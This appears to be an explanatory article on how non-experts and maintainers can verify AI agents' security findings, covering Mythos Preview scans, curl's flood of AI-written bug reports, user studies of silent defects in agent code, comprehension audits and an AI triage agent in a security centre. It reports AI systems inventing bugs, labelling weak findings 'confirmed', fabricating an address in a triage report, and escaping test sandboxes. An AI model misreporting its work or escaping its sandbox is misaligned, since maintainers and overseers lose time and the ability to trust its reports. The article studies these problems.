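That only works for rules she knows. In another of the logic flaws, the Linux kernel revealed one of its memory addresses by design. One of the kernel's defences depends on attackers not knowing where things are in memory, so the address helps them get around it. A layperson could run the proof of concept, see a long number and not realise that anything had gone wrong.

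An agent may also report flaws without any proof. Cloudflare found that models asked to look for bugs will report some even when the code has none. Reports hedged with words such as "possibly" or "in theory" far outnumber the solid ones. Mythos Preview's reports were less hedged than those of earlier models and more often included a proof of concept, which made them quicker to accept or dismiss. Cloudflare sets up its system to report too much rather than miss something, which makes sense for a company with staff and software to sort the results.

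Cloudflare also saw more false positives in projects written in C and C++, the languages in which AddressSanitizer gave Anthropic clean results. These findings are compatible because C and C++ allow more kinds of memory error, so there are more possible bugs for a model to flag, and AddressSanitizer can check each one only after the agent has written a working test for it.

A non-expert could ignore every finding that comes without a working test. This would remove most of the noise, but also any real flaw that the agent noticed and failed to demonstrate. She would not be able to tell which of the discarded findings were real.

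### What a working exploit leaves open

A test that only produces a crash gives little indication of how severe the flaw is. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old memory error in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. The error did cause a crash, but Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical because they thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

A full exploit is better evidence that a flaw is dangerous. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a flaw that looked harmless in the source code because a standard defence should have blocked any attack. The researchers noticed that the defence did not apply there only after the model's exploit gave complete control of the server. A flaw may still be dangerous if the agent fails to exploit it. The model also found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, and it could not exploit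 any of them after several thousand scans, but a better model or a skilled person might succeed.

A working exploit has only been shown to work on the set-up where it was tested. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for Firefox, but the test version lacked the browser's other layers of defence and its sandbox, which confines a web page's code. The two Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues explain in detail need a non-default setting that most hardened machines disable. An untrained engineer who saw either kind succeed would not know which protections were missing.

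A real flaw may still be in a part of the program that no outsider can reach. Cloudflare uses a separate agent to trace whether an attacker's input from outside the system can reach the flaw, and considers this the most important stage of its process.

A working exploit, like a contest token, does not show whether the agent stayed within its limits. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave separate results for a later model on finding vulnerabilities and on escaping from test environments. Users who see only the exploit learn only about the agent's ability to find vulnerabilities.

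Side effects can be part of the exploit itself. The FreeBSD exploit took control by adding the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in as administrator, and the key stays there unless someone removes it. One of the Linux exploits altered the machine's shared working copy of a system program, so every user who ran that program would get the altered version. Neither change matters on a machine that the tester discards afterwards. On the shop's live server, the added key would leave behind a login that could confuse a later test and that a real attacker might find.

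Repairs have the same weakness. Cloudflare let the model write its own patches and found that a few fixed the original bug but broke something else that the code depended on. If this happened to the shop's website, the owner's test with two accounts would show that the flaw was gone, but she might not find out for weeks that, say, refunds had stopped working.

### How the HAWK attack was checked

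Anthropic had an unusually good check for one of its most technical results, an attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK. Digital signatures prove that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. HAWK's designers built it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on it in about 60 hours.

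The researcher who directed the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematics behind HAWK. Most of the researcher's advice was about project management, such as how the agents should keep track of their ideas. To check the result, the agents built a complete test of the attack. Such a test requires no knowledge of lattices. Someone generates a key pair, gives the attack only the public key, and sees whether it recovers the secret key.

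Other people checked the attack too. Anthropic consulted academics, sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and later published the code. The attack is expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026), so outsiders with a large machine can repeat the test.

The published code attacks only the smallest version, HAWK-256, where it reduces the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are also weaker than their designers thought, but breaking them remains impractical. Nobody can run the attack on them to the end, so confirming that they are weaker depends on experts checking the mathematics.

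Anthropic's second result that day depended entirely on experts. Mythos Preview had improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack requires the encrypted versions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, far too many to obtain in practice. In the three days before the main idea emerged, the researcher sent the agent only three substantive messages, which contained no cryptography and were mostly instructions to keep the same target and look for something harder and worth publishing.

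The model took about a week to develop the attack. Two researchers who were not cryptographers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The team spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the attack and write the paper. A person with no training could have sent the same three messages, but could not have run or read the resulting proof.

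## Bug reports whose senders could not judge them

A user who can't check an agent's work can still send it to someone who can. If the shop owner's agent reported a flaw in the ready-made shop software, she might forward the report to the software's developers. A mistaken report might waste a day of their time but only a few minutes of hers.

The developers of curl have dealt with such reports since 2023. Their program has an estimated thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Its security team had seven members when Stenberg spoke to Help Net Security for *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder*. From April 2019, anyone who reported a real vulnerability through the platform HackerOne could earn a reward. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* gives typical rewards of $500 for a low-severity flaw and almost $5,000 for a high-severity one. When he wrote it, the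 project had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 of them, about 15%, as vulnerabilities.

So most reports were wrong, or at least not about security, even before AI-written ones became common. The team could tolerate this because the worst reports were easy to recognise.

### A false report that read well

In the autumn of 2023, a sender warned the curl project that the fix for an unpublished flaw had leaked onto the internet. The sender mentioned having used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Stenberg soon saw that the report mixed up details from older flaws, and he closed it without much effort.

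The report that arrived on 28 December 2023 was harder to assess. It described a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for exchanging messages over a connection that stays open. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. The report was neat and detailed, and it included a proposed fix. Stenberg did not know the sender, who had a decent reputation score on HackerOne.

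Within nineteen minutes, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding an overflow. He asked where exactly it would happen. The sender's answers to this and further questions contained more invented detail, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon. He is not certain that an AI wrote the answers, but he saw several signs of it.

An overflow happens at a specific place in the code, where the program copies data without checking that it fits. Stenberg could look for that place. Someone who cannot read C can judge only the report's text, and a true report would have much the same technical vocabulary, orderly explanation and suggested fix. A working test would have helped the sender, because AddressSanitizer finds nothing when no overflow occurs.

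Stenberg concluded that better-looking false reports are worse for the project because the team takes longer to dismiss them. A more fluent model therefore makes the reviewer's job harder unless it is also more accurate.

### Why warnings and bans did not work

The share of reports that were confirmed fell below 5% starting in 2025. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (July 2025) estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop", or worthless AI-generated reports, so many of the invalid reports were not obviously written by AI. He suspected that AI had misled some of those senders too. He also considered whether earlier researchers had already found the easy flaws, but the team confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, so many remained for better tools to find.

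curl asked senders to declare whether they had used AI. The Bard report shows how this could save time, but it depended on senders being honest, and Stenberg thought some were hiding it. The declaration also says little about whether a report is true. By the autumn of 2026, AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports curl had recently received, and most of them described real problems.

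The project also threatened to ban people who sent slop. According to It's FOSS's *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026), the slop kept coming after Stenberg made that threat in May 2025. Most reporters have never contacted curl before and many use pseudonyms, so they lose little if they are banned. A ban also comes after somebody has already spent time reading the report.

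Public ridicule has the same limits. It might deter a person who knows that a report is worthless, but a sender who believes the AI's findings has no reason to think the warning applies to them. It could also put off a careful beginner who has found a real bug.

The curl project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed the reward for giving people "too strong incentives" to find and make up problems. Yet HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise in reports at other open-source projects with rewards, such as Ruby and Node. Money was probably part of the reason, but it does not explain why curl had so much more trouble than those projects.

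### Better reports, and more of them

curl moved its reporting to GitHub in February, found the system there unsuitable, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the reward. The reports that arrived from then on were much better. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the confirmed share at 15–16%, about where it had been before the fall, with roughly twice as many reports as in 2025. The share describing an ordinary bug had also risen. He later wrote that slop had practically disappeared since the spring.

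Ending the reward may have kept some careless senders away, but when someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg replied, under the name bagder, that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In an informal poll, people from Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they had seen the same trend, and not all of those projects had just ended a reward programme.

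The better reports still take work. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending nearly all his time checking claims, judging their importance, writing fixes and explaining them to users. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that they could recover.

In October, they began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping that outsiders would share the work. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. The excess of reports therefore now affects curl's users as well as the people who read the reports.

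### What "confirmed" meant in the Mythos report

The curl team accepted only one of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in the Mythos report of May 2026, and rated its severity low. According to Stenberg's account on daniel.haxx.se, three others were false positives because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. The team considered the fifth an ordinary bug.

The word "confirmed" came from the AI. According to the report's note on method, confirmation involved inspecting the source code again in the main session, which is a weaker check than the crash tests Anthropic used for memory errors.

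A test might not have caught the three false positives anyway. A test can show a function behaving in a way the documentation already warns about, and a non-expert would take this as proof of a vulnerability. The shop owner sets the security policy for her own site, but the maintainers set it for curl. She cannot decide what programmers who use curl should expect from it, and she would need to know the documentation well to find out.

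She would probably have accepted all five findings. If she had then paid for five urgent repairs, four would have fixed things that were not vulnerabilities.

The model did better when it did not have to judge security. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg concluded from the scan that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. Some of the experts in SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* thought the result reflected how secure curl already was. Neither explanation, even if true, would help a user decide which of the five findings to believe.

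A larger scan in November had similar trouble with the boundary between bugs and vulnerabilities. Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a test that reproduced the problem. Stenberg reports the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The team had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have confirmed a few more earlier in the year. Unlike the invented overflow of 2023, 41 of the 45 findings identified something worth fixing.

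In the completely wrong finding, the AI warned of a vulnerability in curl code that was correct. A user who trusted the report and replaced the code as the AI recommended would have introduced that vulnerability.

### Google's pause

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its reward programme for open-source software. The programme covers software that Google releases, such as the Go programming language and the web framework Angular. Google attributed this to "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

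This seems to conflict with Stenberg's view that slop has gone. The reason may be that Google was still offering money and curl was not, or that the two are counting different things. Even in the spring, a good period for curl, about 85% of its reports did not describe a vulnerability, so Google's "not valid" could include real bugs with no effect on security. Google has given too little detail to tell.

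Google suggests that researchers turn to its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Stenberg also finds proposed code changes easier to handle than reports. Some 200 automated jobs test each change to curl, and nobody has to look at it until it passes. The sender can leave an agent to deal with the failures, which takes none of the maintainers' time. The tests filter out a lot of bad work before it reaches a person, although passing them does not prove that a change repairs a real flaw.

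### Who pays for the checking

According to the website CoClaw, Stenberg said in July 2025 that each report took three or four members of the security team 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. If all reports took about that long, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability when 5% of reports were valid, compared with 10 to 80 hours at the earlier rate of 15%.

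For the sender, even a 5% chance of being right was worth about $61, since curl's average reward was $1,220, and sending a report took only a prompt and some copying. An unchecked AI report was presumably much less likely to be right than the average report, but a sender who could not judge it would not know that. If it was wrong, the sender lost a little reputation on an account that might not carry their real name.

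A trained tester usually discards weak findings before reporting anything. A non-expert can't do this and may be overconfident about what the AI has produced, so whoever receives the report has to sort the findings instead. Anthropic pays outside experts to check many of its findings before disclosing them, whereas the shop owner would be asking the developers to do that work for free, probably without realising it.

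Stenberg now asks senders to begin with a short paragraph, written by a human, that explains the problem and the harm it could do. Those who can't write one don't understand the flaw well enough and should learn more. A sender could still ask an AI to write the paragraph, although Stenberg says AI text is generally easy to recognise.

### The real flaws that AI found

AI-assisted reports have also made curl safer. Stenberg reports that the security company Aisle used AI tools to find flaws that led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person had found. In September 2026, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported a high-severity flaw that could let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. A successful attack would have been very difficult, but the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks.

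Stenberg therefore rejects calls to ignore reports made with AI. The flaws exist no matter who finds them, and attackers can use the same tools. He also does not care how experienced the sender is, as long as the report is good.

However, Aisle and Anthropic employ skilled people, and Aisle's staff have themselves written dozens of changes to curl, so their success is weak evidence about what an untrained person would contribute. Some non-experts have probably sent curl valid reports, but the project cannot count them because it rarely knows who the senders are.

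Even good reports leave a few maintainers doing work that benefits billions of users. Stenberg promised that paying customers would still get help during the July pause, hoping that companies might buy support contracts, but no new company signed up.

### Whether liability would help

Economists have studied a similar problem in *credence goods*, services such as car repair where the customer can see whether the car runs but not whether it needed a new part. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment with 936 participants on what protects the buyer.

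Each buyer needed either a major or a minor treatment but did not know which. The seller set a price for each treatment, and the buyer decided whether to trade. The seller learned what the buyer needed only after that decision, then chose a treatment and charged one of the two prices. Buyers who traded had to pay whether or not the treatment was sufficient, but they received a fixed value only if it was.

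The researchers varied two rules. Under *liability*, the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem, but could still provide more than the buyer needed or charge for work not done. Under *verifiability*, the seller could charge only for the treatment provided, but could still choose the wrong one.

In theory, either rule should be enough. With verifiability, for instance, a seller who earns the same profit on both treatments gains nothing by choosing the wrong one, so buyers can look for sellers who price that way. In the experiment, liability was crucial, while verifiability had a minor effect at best. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before also helped little. Competition lowered prices, but without liability, sellers still often provided too little.

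An agent's log is a form of verifiability. The shop owner can use it to see what the agent did, but not whether her site needed something else. The experiment suggests she would gain more from a provider who had to put things right when the agent missed a flaw.

The comparison has limits. The sellers knew what the buyer needed and could profit from cheating, whereas an agent may just be wrong. The experiment also prevented liable sellers from providing too little. In real life, someone would first have to discover the missed flaw, which the shop owner might never do, and then prove that the provider was responsible.

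Liability could even make things worse for maintainers. A provider that has to pay for missed flaws, but not for false positives, has a reason to report everything that looks suspicious. Its customers would then forward more doubtful findings to projects like curl, which have no contract with the provider and no claim against it.

Charging people to submit a report would shift some of the burden back to the sender. Stenberg has so far decided against it, because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. He has not ruled it out.

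## Programmers who approved faulty code with confidence

Many of the people who sent false reports to curl presumably could not read the code they were reporting on. A laboratory experiment from October 2026 suggests that people who can read code are harder to fool, but by less than they think.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write small Python functions with a coding agent that the researchers had set up to make mistakes. All the participants knew some Python, with six rating themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. The tasks resembled parts of a gym's software, with class timetables, check-ins and members' bills.

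Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered correct code for one task, code with an obvious error for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. A silent defect is an error in finished work that the checks available to the user don't catch. Here, those were automatic checks whose contents the participants could not see. Code with an obvious error failed these checks and came with a comment pointing to the problem.

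The participants had a brief that listed every requirement, and they could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They were also told in the instructions that the automatic checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

Participants repaired 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. Beginners repaired 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced figures are imprecise because they come from six and seven people respectively. Participants who often delegated work to AI agents were not measurably better at catching an agent's mistakes.

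### The missing refund

In the billing task, the agent's code had to calculate each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. A refund should reduce the total, and a cancelled charge should not change it. The agent's code ignored both, so a member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund would still have a total of $40.

A participant could rerun the example from the brief or ask the agent to check its work, but neither would necessarily reveal the defect. Entering a cancelled charge is a sensible test for this task, but the code handled cancellations correctly. An approved charge followed by an equal refund exposes the defect, because the total should be zero and isn't. The participant still has to notice the wrong total, correct the code and test it again. They could also find the mistake by reading the code.

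Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got along this path in all 71 cases:

| How the attempt ended | Silent defects |
|---|---:|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 |
| Only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 28 |

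Almost everyone made some attempt to check the code. In 23 of the 43 failures, the largest group, participants checked again without testing anything in particular. Participants who produced evidence of the defect understood it in 30 of 35 cases and missed it in the other five, so the difficulty was mostly in thinking of the right test.

Some participants left that thinking to the agent too. One asked it to write tests and then ran them. This can work, but *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that users must then check both the code and whether the tests capture what they wanted. An agent that has misunderstood refunds could easily write a test that expects the wrong total.

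Nine of twelve people repaired the billing code, the easiest of the six tasks. Only one of twelve repaired the hardest, in which the code had to combine overlapping bookings for a room. The agent had written "<=" instead of "<", so the code also combined bookings when one ended exactly as the next began. The overall figure of 39% is an average over these six defects, and a different set could have produced a very different figure.

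### Feeling careful and catching errors

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had missed or failed to repair a silent defect. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for repaired defects and 4.12 for unrepaired ones, so a participant's confidence was almost useless for judging whether the code was right.

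Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether people had caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But people who caught a defect also had to repair it and test the repair, so these averages don't prove that slower checking finds more.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and these ratings were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings, since people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than people who rated themselves low. Finding a defect may also have made people feel afterwards that they had been thorough.

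Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for outward signs of careful checking. People who repaired a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements gave no reliable signal. Software that uses visible activity to measure how carefully a user is checking could therefore give misleading results.

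*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a larger experiment. In it, 86 Python programmers read short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code stating something that must be true of the function's result. They accepted 74% of the true assertions but rejected only 49% of the false ones, about the same as tossing a coin. They were equally confident in their judgments of true and false assertions.

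Plain-language explanations did not make the programmers more accurate. When an explanation left out one of an assertion's conditions, they were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. This is worrying for the owner of the bicycle-parts shop, because the plain-language explanation is the only part of a technical report she can follow.

Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experienced programmers judged assertions better, but advanced programmers did best in the gym tasks. Experience may help people choose what to test more than it helps them judge a line of code by looking at it. Or the advanced programmers' better results in the gym study may be partly luck, because so few beginners and advanced programmers took part.

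Outside the laboratory, too, programmers' confidence seems unrelated to how they check code. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 scientists' descriptions of a task they had done with AI. Just over half mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Their confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they described, but it was related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more. These descriptions are recollections, and some people may have done checks they did not mention.

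### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the very next task, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but they call it only suggestive. Participants caught 40% of all silent defects that came at any point after a visible failure, about the same as the 39% they caught of those that came before one.

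Still, the pattern fits the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One described checking the AI's work at first and stopping once it had done well. Another had started checking again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. If one good result is enough to restore trust, users of a reliable agent get very little practice at doubting it.

Learning about their own mistakes may have helped participants more. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they repaired rose from 28% in that round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks more often led them to recognize the defect. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because everyone saw their results before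 the second round and there was no group to compare them with.

Confidence fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09. Few users outside a laboratory get such a report. Someone who approves a silent defect may learn of it only when it causes damage, and in security an attacker may be the first to find it.

### Developers' shortcuts in everyday work

Professionals don't examine everything either. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the interviews may reflect one company's habits.

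Much of the developers' control came before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones that they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards, they reviewed the result, and the researchers identified four shortcuts they used:

- treating the agent's plan as an account of what it had actually done
- taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct
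- skimming the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary of changes
- trusting the agent on subjects they did not know

The second shortcut failed in the gym tasks, and the fourth describes the shop owner's whole situation. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another said they usually had to trust the model when it used a code library they didn't know. A third gave two agents the same task and felt safer when the agents agreed, although both can make the same mistake.

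Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, since checking everything could take more time than the agent saves. But most of these developers gave the agent small tasks, which made it safer to leave it unwatched. An overnight search for vulnerabilities, like the ones Anthropic's engineers requested, is a much larger job.

Reviewing code also doesn't show what an agent did while writing it. A command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished program. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

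Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not, so knowing about the danger was not associated with closer checking. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and have more requests to approve. A careful code reviewer may be able to tell the shop owner whether a repair is sound without knowing what the agent changed elsewhere on her site.

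### Without any Python

The gym study may in some ways make people look worse than they are. The tasks were short and artificial, and mistakes had no consequences. One participant said they would have checked a high-stakes task more. The researchers also planted the defects, so the results do not show how often a current agent would make such mistakes.

In other ways, the study made the job easier than real work. Participants had a complete list of requirements, code short enough to read and a warning that passing the checks was not enough. The agent was also wrong in four of their six tasks, which should have made them more suspicious than a user whose agent is nearly always right.

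The best comparison for people who cannot program is a survey by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), *From Prompting to Verification*, of 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals who build software by describing what they want to an AI. The three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality and tended to agree that it can look right while hiding deeper problems. But non-developers were more likely to give up on fixing errors because they could not understand the code. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before use, and the only respondents who said they never checked it were non-developers.

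Fawzy and colleagues then compared people with similar amounts of practice. The differences between the groups were no longer significant, but people who did more coding without AI checked more often. This suggests the skill comes from programming rather than from a job title, though the survey relies on self-reports.

A visible failure also helps a non-programmer less, because they can see that something is wrong but not what to do about it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a case in which a user pasted 31 error messages in a row back to the AI.

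The billing task is more encouraging because thinking of the test that exposed the defect required understanding refunds, not Python. The shop owner handles refunds and might think of that test sooner than a student would. She could also run it on her own site without writing code, by buying something from a test account and refunding it. She may do nearly as well as the programmers at catching defects that break a rule she knows.

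Security flaws more often break rules she does not know. Nobody has given her a list of everything a safe login page must refuse to do, so she can't check the code against requirements as the participants could. The beginners had a list of requirements and knew some Python, but still repaired only about one silent defect in six, and she would probably do worse on flaws like these.

### Examining the people who approve the work

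The participants' approval was worth little when they did not understand what they had approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing such understanding directly at the companies building the most advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the code.

In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work, study it and question the people responsible for it. The experts give short notice, to prevent cramming, and the questioning resembles a doctoral oral exam. Those questioned may use software to find and display their work, but may not use AI to analyse it or produce answers. For every important part, at least one of them must be able to explain what it does, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They do not have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since nobody fully can.

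The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause work on that part and any release that depends on it until the team fixes the problem. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything.

One of the paper's fictional cases shows why the questioning matters. A team has a program that runs experiments, ranks the resulting AI models and passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of it, people reviewed every change, and the automatic tests passed. The team's leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to an experiment that stops early, the leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished experiment could win. Nobody knows whether one has, and the team fails the audit.

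The leader's first answers would have satisfied most listeners. The gap emerged only because the auditor knew enough to ask a second question.

The proposal relies on checking a sample. If a share *p* of all work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding a failure takes 17 audits when a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 when 5% would. Sampling can reveal that a company is losing control of its own code, but it will miss many individual failures.

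Bodkin and colleagues also studied public AI projects and found signs that reviewers are paying less attention. In spring 2026, people still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, as they had in early 2024, but they left less than half as many comments per thousand lines. For changes that showed traces of AI, comments fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate. Some of the decline may be harmless, for instance if changes have become longer and more routine.

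No company has tried the audits yet. The paper estimates that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting set-up.

The shop owner would fail such an audit at the first technical question, even after an evening of preparation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four things an effective overseer needs, taken from earlier research: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over their own behaviour and the motivation to do the job properly. She could have all of these except the knowledge, which an audit can test but not provide.

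The programmers in the gym study went wrong partly because nothing showed them that they had not understood the code. If the owner tried to explain the agent's repair aloud and could not, she would at least know that she was approving it on trust. Stenberg's rule that a person must explain each curl report in their own words works in a similar way. But a sender who has misunderstood a flaw can still write a clear explanation, and it takes someone with Stenberg's expertise to notice the mistake, so the owner could not tell whether her own explanation was right.

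She could have someone else take the examination. Bodkin and colleagues do not require every team member to understand everything, as long as someone responsible understands each important part. The freelancer who modified her shop software could fill that role, and another expert could question him. He would have to study the agent's work before she accepted it, because only what people understood when they approved the work counts in the audit.

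## Security teams that check an AI's findings

A freelancer who examined the shop owner's agent would check an AI's security work once. Analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them, do similar checks all day. They triage alerts from monitoring software, sorting them by whether they are real and how much they matter. Most alerts are harmless, but someone has to look into each one to find out.

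Vendors now sell AI tools that they say can do this work autonomously. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), who analysed 892 posts from cybersecurity forums on Reddit, note that there is little evidence of how security teams use them. Two research groups have gathered some by joining working centres and building AI tools with the analysts there.

### One alert, from arrival to closure

On 6 July 2026, the centre at a large university received an alert that a computer on its network had contacted a web address made of four common words joined by hyphens, followed by "trycloudflare.com". Cloudflare provides such addresses for tunnels, which let people reach a machine on a private network from outside. A student might set up a tunnel for a project, but an intruder might also use one to control a machine they have broken into. The alert included an instruction to find out whether the traffic was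 legitimate. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the alert with identifying details removed.

An analyst working by hand would first look up the outside address in services that collect reports of malicious sites. They would then search the centre's logs to find which internal address had made the connection, check which device was using that address at the time, and look up the device's owner in another system. Each step depends on the result of the last, so analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. The analyst decides whether this is an attack only after these lookups, then writes a report with screenshots as evidence and closes the ticket or passes it on.

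Before deciding on an alert, the analyst gives the agent a ticket number, and the agent does the lookups and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. The analyst can correct the draft, ask for more or throw it away, and files the final report under their own name. All the agent's tools are read-only, so a bad run wastes an investigation but cannot change anything in the centre's systems.

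The agent was often unsure about tunnel alerts. Analysts closed 15 of those uncertain cases as harmless because they knew that students at the university run their own devices and set up tunnels. None of the systems the agent could search contained that fact. The shop owner has similar local knowledge. If her agent reported a tunnel on her server, she could ask the freelancer whether he had created it, but she would depend on the agent to tell her that the tunnel was worth asking about.

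### What the university's analysts kept and overruled

The university study lasted about 14 months. Two doctoral students worked as analysts, built the agent and used it, then opened it to colleagues for the last four months. By the end of July, six analysts had used it on 108 tickets. The managers gave access only to more experienced staff, all with at least six months in the centre, because they worried that less experienced staff would miss errors in the agent's reports.

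The analysts ran only three tickets through the agent in the first four weeks, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The text of the agent's reports was correct, but the analysts couldn't tell a real lookup result from one the model had made up. The researchers then had the software take a screenshot of each page it consulted. The model could write only text, so it could not have invented the picture. After that change, analysts ran 105 more tickets through the agent, and in the last four weeks of the records they used it for nearly half of the centre's tickets.

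Analysts treated the agent's evidence and its judgement differently. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts reused at least some of the agent's draft text in 98 of 108 reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 72 and kept its recommendation in 74. In 34 of the 36 cases where they disagreed with the verdict, they chose a less alarming one. They may well have been right, given what they knew about the university. But nobody re-examined the tickets independently, so we don't know from this study how many real attacks the agent or the analysts dismissed.

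In a ticket about a tunnel, the agent invented a suspicious address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The address looked as convincing as the real results in the draft, and an analyst discovered the problem by asking where it had come from. The shop owner could ask her agent the same question, but she would need something like a screenshot to check the answer. In another case, an alert linked to background information about a piece of malware, and the agent reported the malware as though it were on the computer. Recognizing that mistake took some understanding of how alerts are written.

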